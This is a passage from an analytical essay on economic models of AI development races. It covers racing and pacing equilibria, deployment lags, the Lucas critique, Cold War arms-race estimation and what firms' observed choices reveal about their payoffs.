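The cutoffs also show why higher stakes can push behavior in either direction. Suppose the hazard is constant at 0.9 everywhere above the threshold. If α rises from 2 to 3, so that each advance is more profitable, the cutoffs rise to 1 and 1.5 and only racing remains. If α stays at 2 and the hazard rises to 1.2, only pacing remains. News that powerful AI is close could plausibly raise both α and the hazard, so a modeler who knows only that the stakes have gone up can't predict which region the firms will end up in.

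If β, the harm from a rival's progress, rises from 1 to 1.5, the lower cutoff falls to 0.25 and the upper one stays at 1. Joint restraint becomes easier to sustain because each firm gains more from its rival's slowdown, but a firm still loses as much by slowing down alone. The range of hazards in which both outcomes are possible therefore widens.

### The same record before the threshold

In both profiles, firms go at full speed whenever the leading capability is below the safety threshold, whether they are tied, behind or ahead. Below the threshold there is no danger to avoid, so slowing down would only reduce profit.

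In the worked case, suppose both firms start one unit below the threshold. They gain one unit of capability per period while the threshold rises by half a unit, so they reach it after two periods. Until then, their speeds and profits are the same under either profile, and no disaster can happen. After that, firms that pace drop to half speed, while firms that race stay at the same speed.

Economists call two models observationally equivalent when they predict the same data. A statistical test compares how probable the data are under each hypothesis, and here the probabilities are equal. A modeler who starts out thinking racing and pacing equally likely should still think so after two periods of perfect observations, and collecting data more often would not help. Reduced-form calibration would be more misleading, because it would produce the rule that firms always go at full speed, which fits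 every observation and predicts racing.

This failure differs from Lucas's examples, in which people's decision rules change because their expectations change. Here, a firm that paces follows the same rule throughout, and nobody learns anything surprising. Part of the rule covers what to do at the threshold, and the firm has not yet had occasion to act on that part, so its past behavior shows only the rest.

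Structural calibration does not solve the problem in the middle region either, because someone who knew α, β, g, the discount rate and the hazard exactly could conclude only that racing and pacing are both possible. The hazard would also be hard to estimate, because it is zero below the threshold. In the worked case, hazards of 0.4, 0.9 and 1.2 fall in three different regions, yet firms that follow either profile produce the same record in all three until they reach the threshold.

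Like the modeler, the firms have difficulty inferring from present behavior what a rival will do near the threshold. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player does its best given its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs can be wrong as long as nothing the player observes contradicts them. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) traces the idea to Battigalli (1987) and Fudenberg and Levine (1993), and notes that less informative feedback lets more wrong beliefs survive. Below the threshold, one firm may expect its rival to slow down later while the rival plans to keep racing. Full-speed development by both firms is consistent with both the expectation and the plan. They would discover the misunderstanding only at the threshold, when one firm slowed down and the other did not.

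The equivalence is exact because Fudenberg and Koh assume that the hazard is zero until the threshold and that both firms know where the threshold is. If some danger began earlier, or if the firms were unsure where the threshold was, firms willing to pace would probably slow down sooner, and the two records would diverge before the threshold. How much warning that would give depends on how gradually the danger builds. The result also covers only speeds and profits. Firms that plan to pace might talk, negotiate or prepare for inspections in ways that firms planning to race would not.

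### When rivals find out late

Pacing works partly because each firm can respond if the other speeds up. But AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* with a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. In their model, a capability becomes visible to rivals and affects profits and risk only when the firm deploys it.

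A firm that secretly goes to full speed can then build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices, and keep it even if the rival races from then on. Whether this temptation destroys pacing depends on the hazard. Pacing fails at any lag if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any lag if it is at or above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, there is a longest lag that pacing can survive, L*, provided that the hazard itself stays below the upper cutoff at every distance.

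Take α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and a discount rate of 3 as before, with a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold. Putting these numbers into their formula, racing in secret for L periods and openly afterward is worth

0.417 − 0.072·e^(−2.4L)

while pacing is worth 0.400. Cheating pays once L exceeds about 0.61 periods, by which time the cheater has a lead of about 0.3. In that time, a firm at full speed would more than triple its profit if its rival stood still. If the hazard is 0.6 instead, L* is only about 0.09. Firms that fear disaster less can tolerate much less secrecy.

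A forecast therefore also depends on the lag staying the same. If labs kept their strongest models internal for longer as those models became more valuable, pacing could become unsustainable even if profits, hazard and everyone's rationality were unchanged. Shortening the lag would help, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator working inside the companies, such as the research organization METR, could do this by tracking internal progress. A shorter lag would not guarantee pacing, because joint racing remains a Nash equilibrium at every positive lag, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its plan alone.

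Gan considers a more drastic form of openness, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research advances everyone's frontier, so each lab bears all the danger it adds. In Gan's model, the labs then slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Real releases fall short of this because they come late and labs keep some of their research private. Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model only requires labs to publish how capable their models are, which reveals much less than publishing how to build them.

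### Unknown payoffs, changing safety and more firms

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing result assumes that each firm knows the other's payoffs and can count on a rational response. *Racing to Ruin* relaxes the second assumption in a model where firms develop at full speed until they stop for good. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the technology does not pass a certain ceiling in any equilibrium, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh note that the ceiling no longer applies when stopping is reversible, so permanent racing can be an equilibrium in the September paper partly because firms there can restart.

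The model then assumes that each firm thinks its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops, and that news of a stop arrives with a delay. A rival that didn't believe in the danger would look the same as a crazy type from outside. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is intermediate, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. When it is high, rational firms are unlikely to race forever in any equilibrium.

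In the numerical example, with an average delay of two periods, the boundaries are about a 9 percent and a 17 percent chance that the rival is rational. At 50 percent, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 percent. The boundaries are low because disaster is so likely in the example. A joint stop is worth 10 times current profit and endless racing only about 1.2 times, so even a modest chance that the rival will follow makes stopping worthwhile. If the danger were smaller, firms would need more trust that the rival would follow. The example still shows that two firms with the same payoffs and technology can behave in opposite ways because of what they believe about each other, and an observer can infer little about those beliefs from a record of full-speed development.

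When firms have little trust in each other, learning sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always make stopping easier. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If the average delay is somewhat longer than 2.3 periods, the firms can stop together. If it is shorter than that but above about 0.6 periods, each prefers to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Below about 0.6 periods, they can stop together again. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where firms have no such doubts and can reverse a pause, a shorter delay never makes pacing harder.

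A larger assumption is that safety progresses at the same rate, g, whether the firms race or pause. Faster safety progress favors restraint because firms give up less growth by keeping to its pace. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the worked case, with a constant hazard of 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5 and only pacing remains. But advocates of racing dispute that g stays the same during a pause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report the advocates' argument that safety research depends on frontier AI, because researchers need powerful systems to study and may need them as assistants. In the extreme case, the threshold would stop moving whenever the firms paused. A pause above it would then give up growth without bringing safety any closer.

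Safety knowledge builds up over time in Gan's model, as the threshold does in Fudenberg and Koh's. A year of safety research at the baseline level multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36. Even so, Gan finds that slowing down increases risk if the danger comes only from having a model in use and is equally large for weak and strong models, because slower development then means more months of exposure before the takeoff ends. Slowing down reduces risk only if the danger grows with capability or comes from the development itself, and if safety researchers can use the extra time.

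In Gan's calibration, more safety work at full speed is a weak substitute for more time. Requiring every lab to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety instead of 5 percent lowers the risk of catastrophe under racing from 75 to 54 percent. The common rule on research shares lowers the risk far more.

The number of labs also affects how hard they race. In the lottery contest, each of n identical labs exerts effort R(n − 1)/n². With R at 21, going from two labs to three lowers each lab's effort from 5.25 to 4.67 but raises the total from 10.5 to 14. Gan similarly finds that when each lab brings a fixed hazard of its own, individual labs may put less into research as their number grows, but the industry's risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. If the industry's hazard instead stays the same as labs are added, each lab also races harder.

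Restraint by one lab also accomplishes less as the number of labs grows. When one of Gan's three labs adopts the slow pace that a common rule would set, the other two slow only part of the way to that pace. The ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms, because each firm that stops can expect the others to stop one after another until all have stopped. But this requires every firm to see every stop and trust every other firm's reasoning, which is less plausible with each additional firm. Fudenberg and Koh prove the three regions of the September model only for two firms.

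### If the threshold has already been passed

Firms may discover the danger after their systems have outpaced safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, existing capabilities remain hazardous during a pause until the safety threshold reaches their level. If the firms are tied at a distance D above the threshold, and it rises by g each period, they must wait D/g periods. Racing avoids the lost growth but takes them further into danger.

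In the worked case with an effective hazard of 0.9, I calculate that tied firms at a distance of 0.2 would have to pause for 0.4 periods, with about a 23 percent chance of disaster while they wait. Pausing is worth 0.295 per unit of current profit and racing 0.251, so the firms pause under the pacing profile. At a distance of 0.7, pausing is worth 0.143 and racing 0.144. The two values are equal at a distance of about 0.65. A pause from there would carry a 93 percent chance of disaster before safety caught up, so the firms do as well to keep racing and collect profits until disaster strikes.

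Beyond that distance, firms again go at full speed under both the racing and pacing profiles. Tied firms act differently under the two profiles only between the threshold and 0.65, a band that racing firms would cross in 1.3 periods if no disaster stopped them. Seeing firms at full speed is therefore informative only to an observer who knows where they are. Below the threshold, full speed doesn't indicate whether firms will later show restraint, and far above it, firms that would have paced earlier have given up on pacing.

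Even inside the band, a short burst of speed can be misleading when one firm is ahead. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader above the threshold does best to race a little longer and then pause, after which its rival catches up and both pace permanently. The effective hazard there is too high for the racing profile to be an equilibrium. A modeler who fitted a rule to the burst would wrongly predict that the race would continue.

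The danger may also never go away. At the end of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard that persists after every firm has stopped. Stopping then prevents only further increases in risk, and tied firms find it worthwhile to stop when

growth in profit from continuing ≤ λ′/(r + λ)

where λ is the current hazard, λ′ is the rate at which more development would raise it, and r is the discount rate. Suppose r is 0.1, λ′ is 0.1 and continuing would raise profit at a rate of 0.2. With a hazard of 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.33 and the firms stop. With a hazard of 1.2, it is 0.08 and they carry on. The firms facing six times the danger are the ones that keep racing, because they expect to lose everything soon anyway. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. It reverses their main result, in which stopping ends the danger and a higher hazard always shortens the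 race.

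## How did economic and arms-race models fare when conditions changed?

Lucas's objection has a mixed record. Economists spent two decades looking for cases where a policy change had upset a fitted model and found few, but their tests had little chance of detecting them. The arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer precedent for an AI race. It ended soon after two political scientists fitted a model to it and found it stable.

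### Looking for broken equations

Marcellino and Salmon (2002), in *Robust Decision Theory and the Lucas Critique*, state the critique in a form that shows how to test it. People choose y according to what they expect the policy x to be next period, and the government sets x partly according to its last value:

y(t+1) = γ · (expected x(t+1)) + ε

x(t+1) = λ · x(t) + v

Here ε and v are random shocks. An economist who can't observe expectations fits y(t+1) = θ · x(t) and finds that θ equals γλ. If γ is 0.5 and λ is 0.9, θ is 0.45. If the government then lets policy changes fade faster, so that λ falls to 0.4 while γ stays the same, θ should fall to 0.2.

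The economist therefore tests first whether the policy process changed, and then whether the fitted coefficient changed with it. If only the policy process changed, economists call the policy variable superexogenous for that equation, and the Lucas critique does not apply to the equation.

The critique did badly on this test at first. Favero and Hendry, who set out the strategy in a 1992 review, concluded that the critique did not apply to their model of American money demand (how much money people choose to hold). In *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995), Ericsson and Irons collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence for the critique. Their own test, on British money demand, also counted against it.

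Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, examined whether the test could detect the critique when it holds. He simulated an economy in which people plan ahead, so that the critique holds by construction. Halfway through, he changed the policy rule without warning and compared the equations fitted to the two halves. The critique mattered quantitatively in this economy, but the test could not reliably detect it in small samples.

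Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, objected that Lindé's simulated economy matched real fluctuations poorly and that his consumption and money-demand equations were too simple to be of current interest. Rudebusch's own study, published in a journal in 2005, tried to explain why models without expectations often appeared stable even when monetary policy changed. By one estimate, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by about 0.8 points for each point of inflation in the 1960s and 1970s, and by about 1.5 points from 1987 on.

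To explain this, Rudebusch simulated economies in which people look ahead to different degrees. Each ran for 120 quarters under an early policy rule and 120 under a later one. He raised some of the rules' estimated responses to inflation because the early rules would otherwise have made the simulated economy unstable. He then fitted a purely backward-looking model to the results and applied a Chow test, which compares how well one equation fits the whole period with how well separate equations fit each half. He did this 5,000 times for each combination of economy and policy change.

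A Chow test at the usual 5 percent significance level finds a break in 5 percent of samples that don't contain one. In Rudebusch's simulated forward-looking economies, where policy had changed, the median detection rate was 6 percent and the highest was 15.8 percent. The simulated conditions made a break easier to detect, since the public learned the new rule at once and the economist knew the date of the change.

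A finding of "no break" is therefore almost no help in judging whether a break occurred. Tests return this result in 95 percent of samples without a break and in a median of 94 percent of samples with one. Someone who thought a break was as likely as not before seeing the result should still put the chance of one at just under 50 percent.

Rudebusch's other result is more favorable to fitted models, because the coefficients changed too little to matter much in practice. For example, the number that measures how long inflation persists varied by at most 0.18 across six historical policy rules. On this evidence, the critique is correct, but its effect in postwar American data was small.

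The main exception was an economy in which spending responds strongly to interest rates. In a simplified version with very forward-looking people, doubling that sensitivity increased one coefficient's range across three policy rules from 0.28 to 0.42. This matters for AI races because effort may respond very strongly to what competitors believe is at stake, as it does in the lottery contest.

*The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* (Lubik and Surico, 2006) argued that economists had been using the wrong test to detect breaks in their equations. The Chow test assumes that an equation's random errors are equally large before and after a policy change, but the change alters the size of the errors as well as the coefficients. In the paper's simulation, the central bank raises its long-run response to a point of inflation from 0.4 to 1.5 points, with 82 quarters before the change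 and 61 after. The Chow test detected the resulting break in the inflation equation 9 percent of the time and in the output equation 3 percent of the time. Allowing for unequal errors raised these rates to 45 and 17 percent.

Lubik and Surico then applied both tests to American data for 1960 to 2005. The ordinary test detected no break in the output or inflation equation. The corrected test detected breaks in both equations and in the Federal Reserve's rule. They dated all three breaks to between 1980 and 1983, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker turned sharply against inflation.

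In Lubik and Surico's simulation, the policy change was also large enough to make a forecast badly wrong. It cut the standard deviation of inflation by two thirds and its persistence from 0.69 to 0.29. If each quarter's inflation depended only on the last quarter's, about 48 percent of a surprise would remain after two quarters under the old rule and 8 percent under the new one. Actual U.S. inflation became steadier and less persistent at about the same time. Luck could explain part of this, since smaller shocks would also have made inflation steadier. But when Lubik and Surico simulated smaller shocks without a change in policy, persistence hardly changed, which is some reason to credit the policy.

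The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Lubik and Surico's study, the early policy is so weak that expectations of inflation can be self-fulfilling, and the economy has many possible equilibria. The later policy leaves only one. When they instead raised the policy response from 1.5 to 2.5, which leaves one equilibrium throughout, even the corrected test detected the break in inflation only 23 percent of the time. Rudebusch considered only policies that leave one equilibrium. It seems that policy can change a good deal without much effect on fitted equations, until it crosses a boundary where the set of possible equilibria changes. Fudenberg and Koh's race model has such boundaries at the hazard levels where racing or pacing stops being an equilibrium.

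Race modelers also have far less data than macroeconomists. Four years of quarterly figures provide 16 observations for each developer, compared with 143 in Lubik and Surico's main simulation and 240 in Rudebusch's. With so few observations, a race model would probably pass a stability test even if the developers had changed their behavior.

### Changes too modest to notice

*Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) gives a reason why old equations often survive. In its model, the money supply grows under a slow or a fast regime. People cannot see which regime they are in, so they infer it from the growth figures using Bayes' rule. A policy action has a direct effect, which is its effect when people's beliefs about the regime stay fixed. It may also have an expectations effect, if it leads people to think the regime has changed. A model fitted under the slow regime captures only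 the direct effect.

Leeper and Zha call an action modest if its direct effect stays well within two standard deviations of the variation people are used to. Such an action gives people little reason to suspect a new regime. But a run of small actions can stop being modest. If every shock counts equally, K shocks in the same direction, each of s standard deviations, add up to sK. K ordinary random shocks partly cancel and typically add up to about √K, so the run is s√K standard deviations from normal. If each shock is two thirds of a standard deviation, no single one would be remarkable, but nine in a row reach the limit of 2.

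Leeper and Zha compared two series of monthly shocks that each total 32 standard deviations. One has a shock of two thirds of a standard deviation every month for four years, and the other has shocks of 8 standard deviations a month for four months and none after that. In the main version, money grows by about 3 percent a year in the slow regime and 13 percent in the fast one.

| Policy action | Direct effect on output after four years | Expectations effect on output |
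|---|---|---|
| Small shock every month | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| Large burst, then nothing | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| Half-size shock every month | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| Small shock every month; fast regime usually lasts 1 year instead of 10 | 3.45 | −1.20 |
| Small shock every month; regimes closer together (6.4 and 9.4 percent growth) | 3.32 | −0.06 |

The effects are in standard deviations of the usual direct effect. Under the small monthly shocks, people's confidence that they are still in the slow regime falls from 98 to 4 percent, and the expectations effect cancels the entire gain in output. The burst makes people nearly certain within months that the regime has changed, but they change their minds when the burst stops. The fitted model is then unreliable for a few months and usable again over longer horizons.

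Leeper and Zha found that many of the actions the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest and that a fitted model can forecast their effects. In *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) still limit such forecasts to modest actions over short horizons, because people would eventually notice a larger or longer departure and adjust. The best interest-rate path they calculated for 2006 and 2007 required large surprises for several quarters in a row, and they concede that this makes continued public surprise less plausible.

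An approach to decisive AI looks immodest by almost every criterion in the table. If AI progress beat its old trend every quarter by two thirds of its usual quarterly variation, each quarter's result would look ordinary, but after nine quarters the total excess would be hard to attribute to chance. The two regimes, ordinary competition for customers and a contest for a lasting advantage, also differ greatly, and the second would not be brief.

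Other changes in AI may well be modest. A startling model release that leads to nothing further resembles the burst, and developers might return to their old habits within a year. A race model fitted to present behavior could also predict reasonably well the effects of a small change in chip prices over the next few quarters.

Even for small changes, Leeper and Zha's measure assumes that people firmly believe in the current regime, and they warn that it can mislead when people don't. AI developers may not have that firm belief. Suppose an unremarkable piece of news is twice as likely when the decisive threshold is near as when it is not. A developer who gave a near threshold a 2 percent chance would raise it to about 4 percent, while one who started at 40 percent would raise it to about 57. The first developer might then keep its plans while the second abandons them. Developers disagree openly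 about how near the threshold is, so minor news may have large effects on some of them.

Marcellino and Salmon give another reason why a fitted rule might last. They argue that fully rational people would have allowed for possible policy changes when they first chose their decision rules, so they would have nothing to revise when a change came. They also describe robust rules, which engineers design to work tolerably well even when some of their assumptions are wrong. One such rule keeps correcting the gap between an actor's position and its target, including past gaps that it failed to close. It can reach the target without forecasting policy.

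An AI company would follow a rule like this if it added computing power whenever its best model fell behind the leader's, until it caught up. It might do so regardless of what it believed about the threshold, as long as it still wanted to match the leader. In that case, a modeler who had fitted the rule could still use it after the stakes rose.

But this argument gives more reason to expect an actor's rule to stay the same than to trust a modeler's estimate of it. Marcellino and Salmon say the critique fails if people anticipated the change and the fitted model correctly captures this anticipation. Past data can't show how an actor planned to respond to something that has never happened, such as the plans to pace that some firms have in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Whether real companies use robust rules is also an empirical question, as Marcellino and Salmon acknowledge it is for people in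 general.

### Reaction and anticipation in the Cold War

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, described an arms race with a pair of equations. Written for yearly changes, they are

Δx = k·y − a·x + g

Δy = l·x − b·y + h

where x and y are the military spending of two states and Δ means the change over the next year. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms. The coefficients a and b measure how much the burden of its own arms holds it back, and g and h stand for grievances or ambitions that would lead it to arm even against an unarmed rival. If ab is larger than kl, spending can settle at a steady level. If it is smaller, spending runs away.

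These equations are decision rules, and estimating k and l from past budgets is reduced-form calibration. Richardson said that the equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think, and Lucas's objection is that people do stop to think.

Small changes in coefficients can have very large effects when an arms race is close to the point where spending grows without limit, although they had small effects in Rudebusch's simulations. Suppose both states have a reaction coefficient of 0.2, a burden coefficient of 0.4 and a grievance of 10. Each settles at a spending level of 10/(0.4 − 0.2), or 50. If alarm about the future raises both reaction coefficients to 0.3, the level doubles to 100. At 0.4, there is no steady level. The outcome depends on the difference between the burden and reaction coefficients, so it becomes more sensitive to changes in either as they get closer.

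Researchers who fitted equations like these to American and Soviet military budgets often found little sign that either side reacted to the other, which was surprising for such a well-known arms race. Part of the reason is that military budgets change slowly, so a state's budget last year predicts this year's very well, and adding the rival's budget improves the prediction only a little. If both budgets also rise steadily for years, it is hard to tell a reaction from a shared trend.

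Foresight can also hide a reaction completely. Suppose Moscow plans to raise its spending from 100 to 130 in three equal yearly steps, and Washington learns of the plan at the start. Washington wants to match half of the total increase and dislikes changing its budget repeatedly, so it goes from 100 to 115 in the first year and stays there. A researcher who compares each American change with the previous year's Soviet change will find no arms race, because the only American increase came after a year in which Soviet spending was flat. Yet the whole American increase was a response to Moscow's plan.

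In a 1988 article, Williams and McGinnis called behavior of this general kind "sophisticated reaction" and presented it as evidence of rational expectations. People have rational expectations if they use all the information available to them and do not keep making the same forecasting mistake. A country with rational expectations responds to what its rival is likely to do, rather than reacting in a fixed way to what the rival has done, as in Richardson's model.

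McGinnis and Williams (1989), in *Change and Stability in Superpower Rivalry*, tested the idea on American and Soviet military spending, diplomatic hostility between the two countries, and American gross national product. They used vector autoregression, which relates each series to the past values of all of them without assuming in advance who reacts to whom. They concluded that each country behaved roughly like a single rational actor with rational expectations about the other, even though many people in each government took part in the decisions.

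The fitted system proved stable when tested against a wide range of shocks, such as an unexpected jump in one side's spending. After a shock, American and Soviet spending both moved in cycles, and the American cycle was shorter.

McGinnis and Williams note that the mismatch between the cycles makes the rivalry harder to analyze. As a made-up example, suppose one country's cycle lasts six years and the other's nine, and both start at a peak. For the first three years, spending falls in both countries. In years seven to nine, it falls in the first country and rises in the second. A researcher who had data only from the first period would think the two countries imitate each other, while one who had data only from the second would think each does the opposite of the other. The leading AI developers' records are about as short as these three-year periods.

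If McGinnis and Williams were right about expectations, the critique applies to their own fitted system. Each country's equation would include its forecasts of what the other will do, just as θ includes λ in the economic example. If Moscow had adopted a new policy and Washington had understood it, the American equation should have changed too. Evidence that actors look ahead therefore also suggests that a model fitted to their past behavior may fail when policy changes.

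Other political scientists doubted that the superpowers looked ahead so well. Goldstein and Freeman named three possibilities in the title of a 1991 article on American, Soviet and Chinese relations: routine, reciprocity or rational expectations. The three are hard to tell apart while governments behave steadily. If a rival's spending grows by 3 percent every year, a government will raise its own by 3 percent whether it is repeating its own last increase, copying its rival's last increase or matching the one it expects next.

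The three kinds of government respond differently when the rival credibly announces a 10 percent cut in arms spending for next year. One that runs on routine keeps increasing its spending, one that reciprocates waits to see the cut before making its own, and one that looks ahead may begin cutting immediately. A reaction coefficient fitted during the steady years would correctly predict only the second government's response. AI companies that are all expanding rapidly could be following any of these three rules.

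### A stable rivalry that ended

McGinnis and Williams's article appeared in December 1989, a month after the Berlin Wall opened. The Soviet Union dissolved two years later. Russian military spending fell to a small fraction of the Soviet level, American spending fell by more than a quarter in real terms over the following decade, and neither returned to its Cold War path.

"Stable" here means that disturbances die away as long as both countries keep responding as they did during the years on record. In the Richardson example with reaction coefficients of 0.2, a shock that adds 10 to both countries' spending shrinks by a fifth each year, leaving about 3 after five years. McGinnis and Williams claimed nothing about how long those responses would last, so the end of one of the two countries doesn't refute their claim.

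Anyone who took "stable" to mean "likely to continue" would have been badly misled. The model was estimated entirely from years of rivalry, so it contained no information about the chance that the rivalry would end. It also included American economic output but not Soviet output, so it could not have represented a Soviet economy that could no longer support the competition.

Some of the missing information was public. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by half a million troops, whatever other countries did. A forecaster who believed him had a reason to discard the old equations a year before the article came out, even though the spending figures up to then gave no reason to.

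The Cold War is less useful as a test of Lucas's specific mechanism, in which behavior changes because expectations do. Soviet goals, the Soviet economy and each side's beliefs about the other all changed within a few years, and then the Soviet Union dissolved. Any one of these changes would probably have reduced spending, so we can't tell from budgets alone how much of the fall came from changed expectations.

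## Does modeling payoffs instead of fitting behavior solve the problem?

Modeling payoffs solves only part of the problem. A modeler who knows what AI labs want, what they believe and what their spending achieves can work out how they would behave if the stakes changed, which isn't possible with a rule fitted to their present behavior. But the modeler has to learn most of this from how the labs behave now, and very different payoffs can produce the same behavior.

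### Working back to the prize

In the two-lab contest, the prize R is F + qW, where F is ordinary profit, W is the value of a decisive advantage, and q is the probability the labs assign to that advantage. Each lab's effort settles at R/4. Structural calibration uses this relationship to infer the prize from observed effort. An effort of 0.5 implies that R is 2, so if the modeler estimates from market data that F is 1, qW must also be 1. The modeler can then change q and recompute the effort. If W is 100 and q rises from 1 to 20 percent, the model gives the correct effort of 5.25, which the rule fitted to the labs' old replies missed.

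Modeling payoffs also handles changes that have no precedent in the data. A tax on computing power raises the cost of effort in the model, and a third lab is one more competitor in the formula. A spending rule fitted to two untaxed labs has no variable for a tax or a third lab.

The correct answer of 5.25 depended on knowing that W is 100. An effort of 0.5 shows only that qW is 1, and many combinations of q and W give that product.

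| q now | W | Effort now | Effort if F rises to 2 | Effort if q doubles | Effort if q reaches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 500 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 25.25 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 5.25 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

All three pairs fit the present perfectly. They also give the same predictions for what happens if ordinary profit rises by a known amount, or if the labs become twice as confident as they are now. But their predictions for what happens when the labs reach a particular level of belief differ by a factor of more than thirty, because that depends on how far the labs' current belief is from that level. A separate measure of q would help distinguish the pairs, but a longer record of the same behavior would not, since every observation reveals the same product.

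The split between F and qW is also uncertain. If the whole prize of 2 is ordinary profit, W is zero and effort stays at 0.5 no matter how strongly the labs come to believe in the threshold.

Timing adds another unknown, which is how much less labs value a prize that is years away. Suppose the threshold moves from ten years off to two, while q and W stay the same. If a lab values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, the discounted prize grows from 1 to 2.3 and effort rises to 0.83. If it values that dollar at 70 cents, the discounted prize grows from 1 to 17.4 and effort rises to 4.6. Labs that look the same when the threshold is ten years off can therefore behave very differently when it is two years off, depending on how patient they are.

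### What a record of choices reveals

Identification is the question of whether unlimited data could single out one value of a parameter. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, answered it for a person or firm that repeatedly chooses among a few options. Each option has a payoff now and affects the situation in which the next choice arises. Random shocks that the modeler can't see make the choices vary.

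Each quarter, a lab might choose to sprint (go at full speed) or hold steady, and it might be behind its rivals, level with them or ahead. That makes six payoffs, one for each option in each position. The record provides only three numbers, the share of quarters in which the lab sprints from each position. More data would make those numbers more precise but would not add a fourth.

Magnac and Thesmar proved that exactly one set of payoffs fits the data once the modeler has assumed three things: how much the actor discounts the future, how the random shocks are distributed, and what one of the options is worth now and later. But under different assumptions, another set of payoffs fits just as well, so the modeler can't tell from the fit which assumptions were right.

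Suppose a lab sprints in 70 percent of quarters and holds steady in the rest. In the logit model, the most common version, the difference in value between two options equals the logarithm of the odds, here ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. One modeler assumes that the lab cares only about the current quarter and concludes that sprinting has an immediate payoff 0.85 higher than holding steady, perhaps because investors reward it. Another assumes that the lab looks ahead and concludes that sprinting lowers the immediate payoff by 1 but brings a future advantage worth 1.85. Both models fit the lab's behavior exactly. Magnac and Thesmar cite Charles Manski's general proof that for any model of a forward-looking actor, a model of a short-sighted actor fits the same choices.

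The difference would matter if AI began to speed up its own development, so that a sprint today brought twice the future advantage. The short-sighted lab would still sprint 70 percent of the time, but the forward-looking lab would sprint 94 percent of the time because its gap would grow from 0.85 to 2.69.

Beliefs are harder to recover than payoffs. Magnac and Thesmar assume that actors have correct expectations about how their situation will evolve, so the modeler can infer those expectations from how often each outcome occurred in the data. They call this "quite a strong assumption". It is reasonable for a firm that has seen demand rise and fall many times. But no one has crossed a decisive AI threshold, so a modeler has no past frequency from which to infer q.

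### Forecasts that survive

A modeler can rely on a forecast without knowing the payoffs if every set of payoffs that fits the data leads to that forecast.

A one-off chip subsidy is such a case. If the government pays the lab an amount worth 1 in the model's units for sprinting this quarter, the value gap rises from 0.85 to 1.85 for both the short-sighted and the forward-looking lab, and both sprint 86 percent of the time. To convert dollars into those units, the modeler would need something like a record of how the lab responded to past changes in chip prices.

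In *Identifying dynamic discrete choice models off short panels*, Arcidiacono and Miller (2020) proved a general version for single actors who plan beyond the end of the data, as AI labs surely do. The data are enough to determine how such an actor would respond to a temporary change in payoffs, but generally not how it would respond to a change in how its situation evolves. A permanent subsidy is also harder to assess than a temporary one, because its value to the lab depends on how often the lab would sprint in years the data don't cover.

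Arcidiacono and Miller allow an exception for models with finite dependence. In an earlier draft, *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models off Short Panels* (2013), they explain that an actor in such a model can erase the long-term effects of a choice within a limited number of periods by choosing suitably afterward. For example, a bus company that fits a new engine is in the same position however badly it treated the old one. The exception applies only if a single action can erase those effects and the modeler knows what that action is worth.

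The effects of some decisions by AI labs later disappear. A lab that rented extra chips last year and one that didn't will have the same hardware once the lease runs out. But if AI speeds up its own development, an early lead keeps growing, and no later choice by the leader simply cancels it. Quitting does erase the effects of earlier choices, since a lab that leaves the race this year ends up as far out of it as one that leaves next year. But a modeler who relies on this would need to know what quitting is worth. Near the threshold, that depends on how the winner treats everyone else, which is one of the least certain payoffs in the problem.

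*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows which forecasts can be identified from observed behavior for almost any change to a single actor's situation. The race examples here illustrate its results.

| Change | Race example | Do present choices settle the response? |
|---|---|---|
| A known amount is added to a payoff | A fixed subsidy for each sprint | Yes |
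| An option disappears | A ban on the largest training runs | Yes, if the remaining options lead where they did before |
| All payoffs grow by the same factor | Every gain and every cost doubles | Yes |
| Payoffs grow by different factors | Winning becomes ten times as valuable but sprinting costs the same | Generally not |
| An option appears | A treaty that labs can join | Only if its payoffs and effects are a suitable mixture of those of existing options |
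| One actor's payoffs replace another's | A state takes over a lab | Not if only some payoffs change; if all do, only when choices have similar enough effects for both |
| Choices lead to different futures | AI speeds up its own development | Generally not |

As competitors approach a decisive threshold, winning would probably become more valuable relative to the cost of sprinting, and a sprint would lead to different outcomes. We generally can't infer from present choices how competitors would respond to either change. We can infer how they would respond to a fixed subsidy, but most people want a race model to forecast something else.

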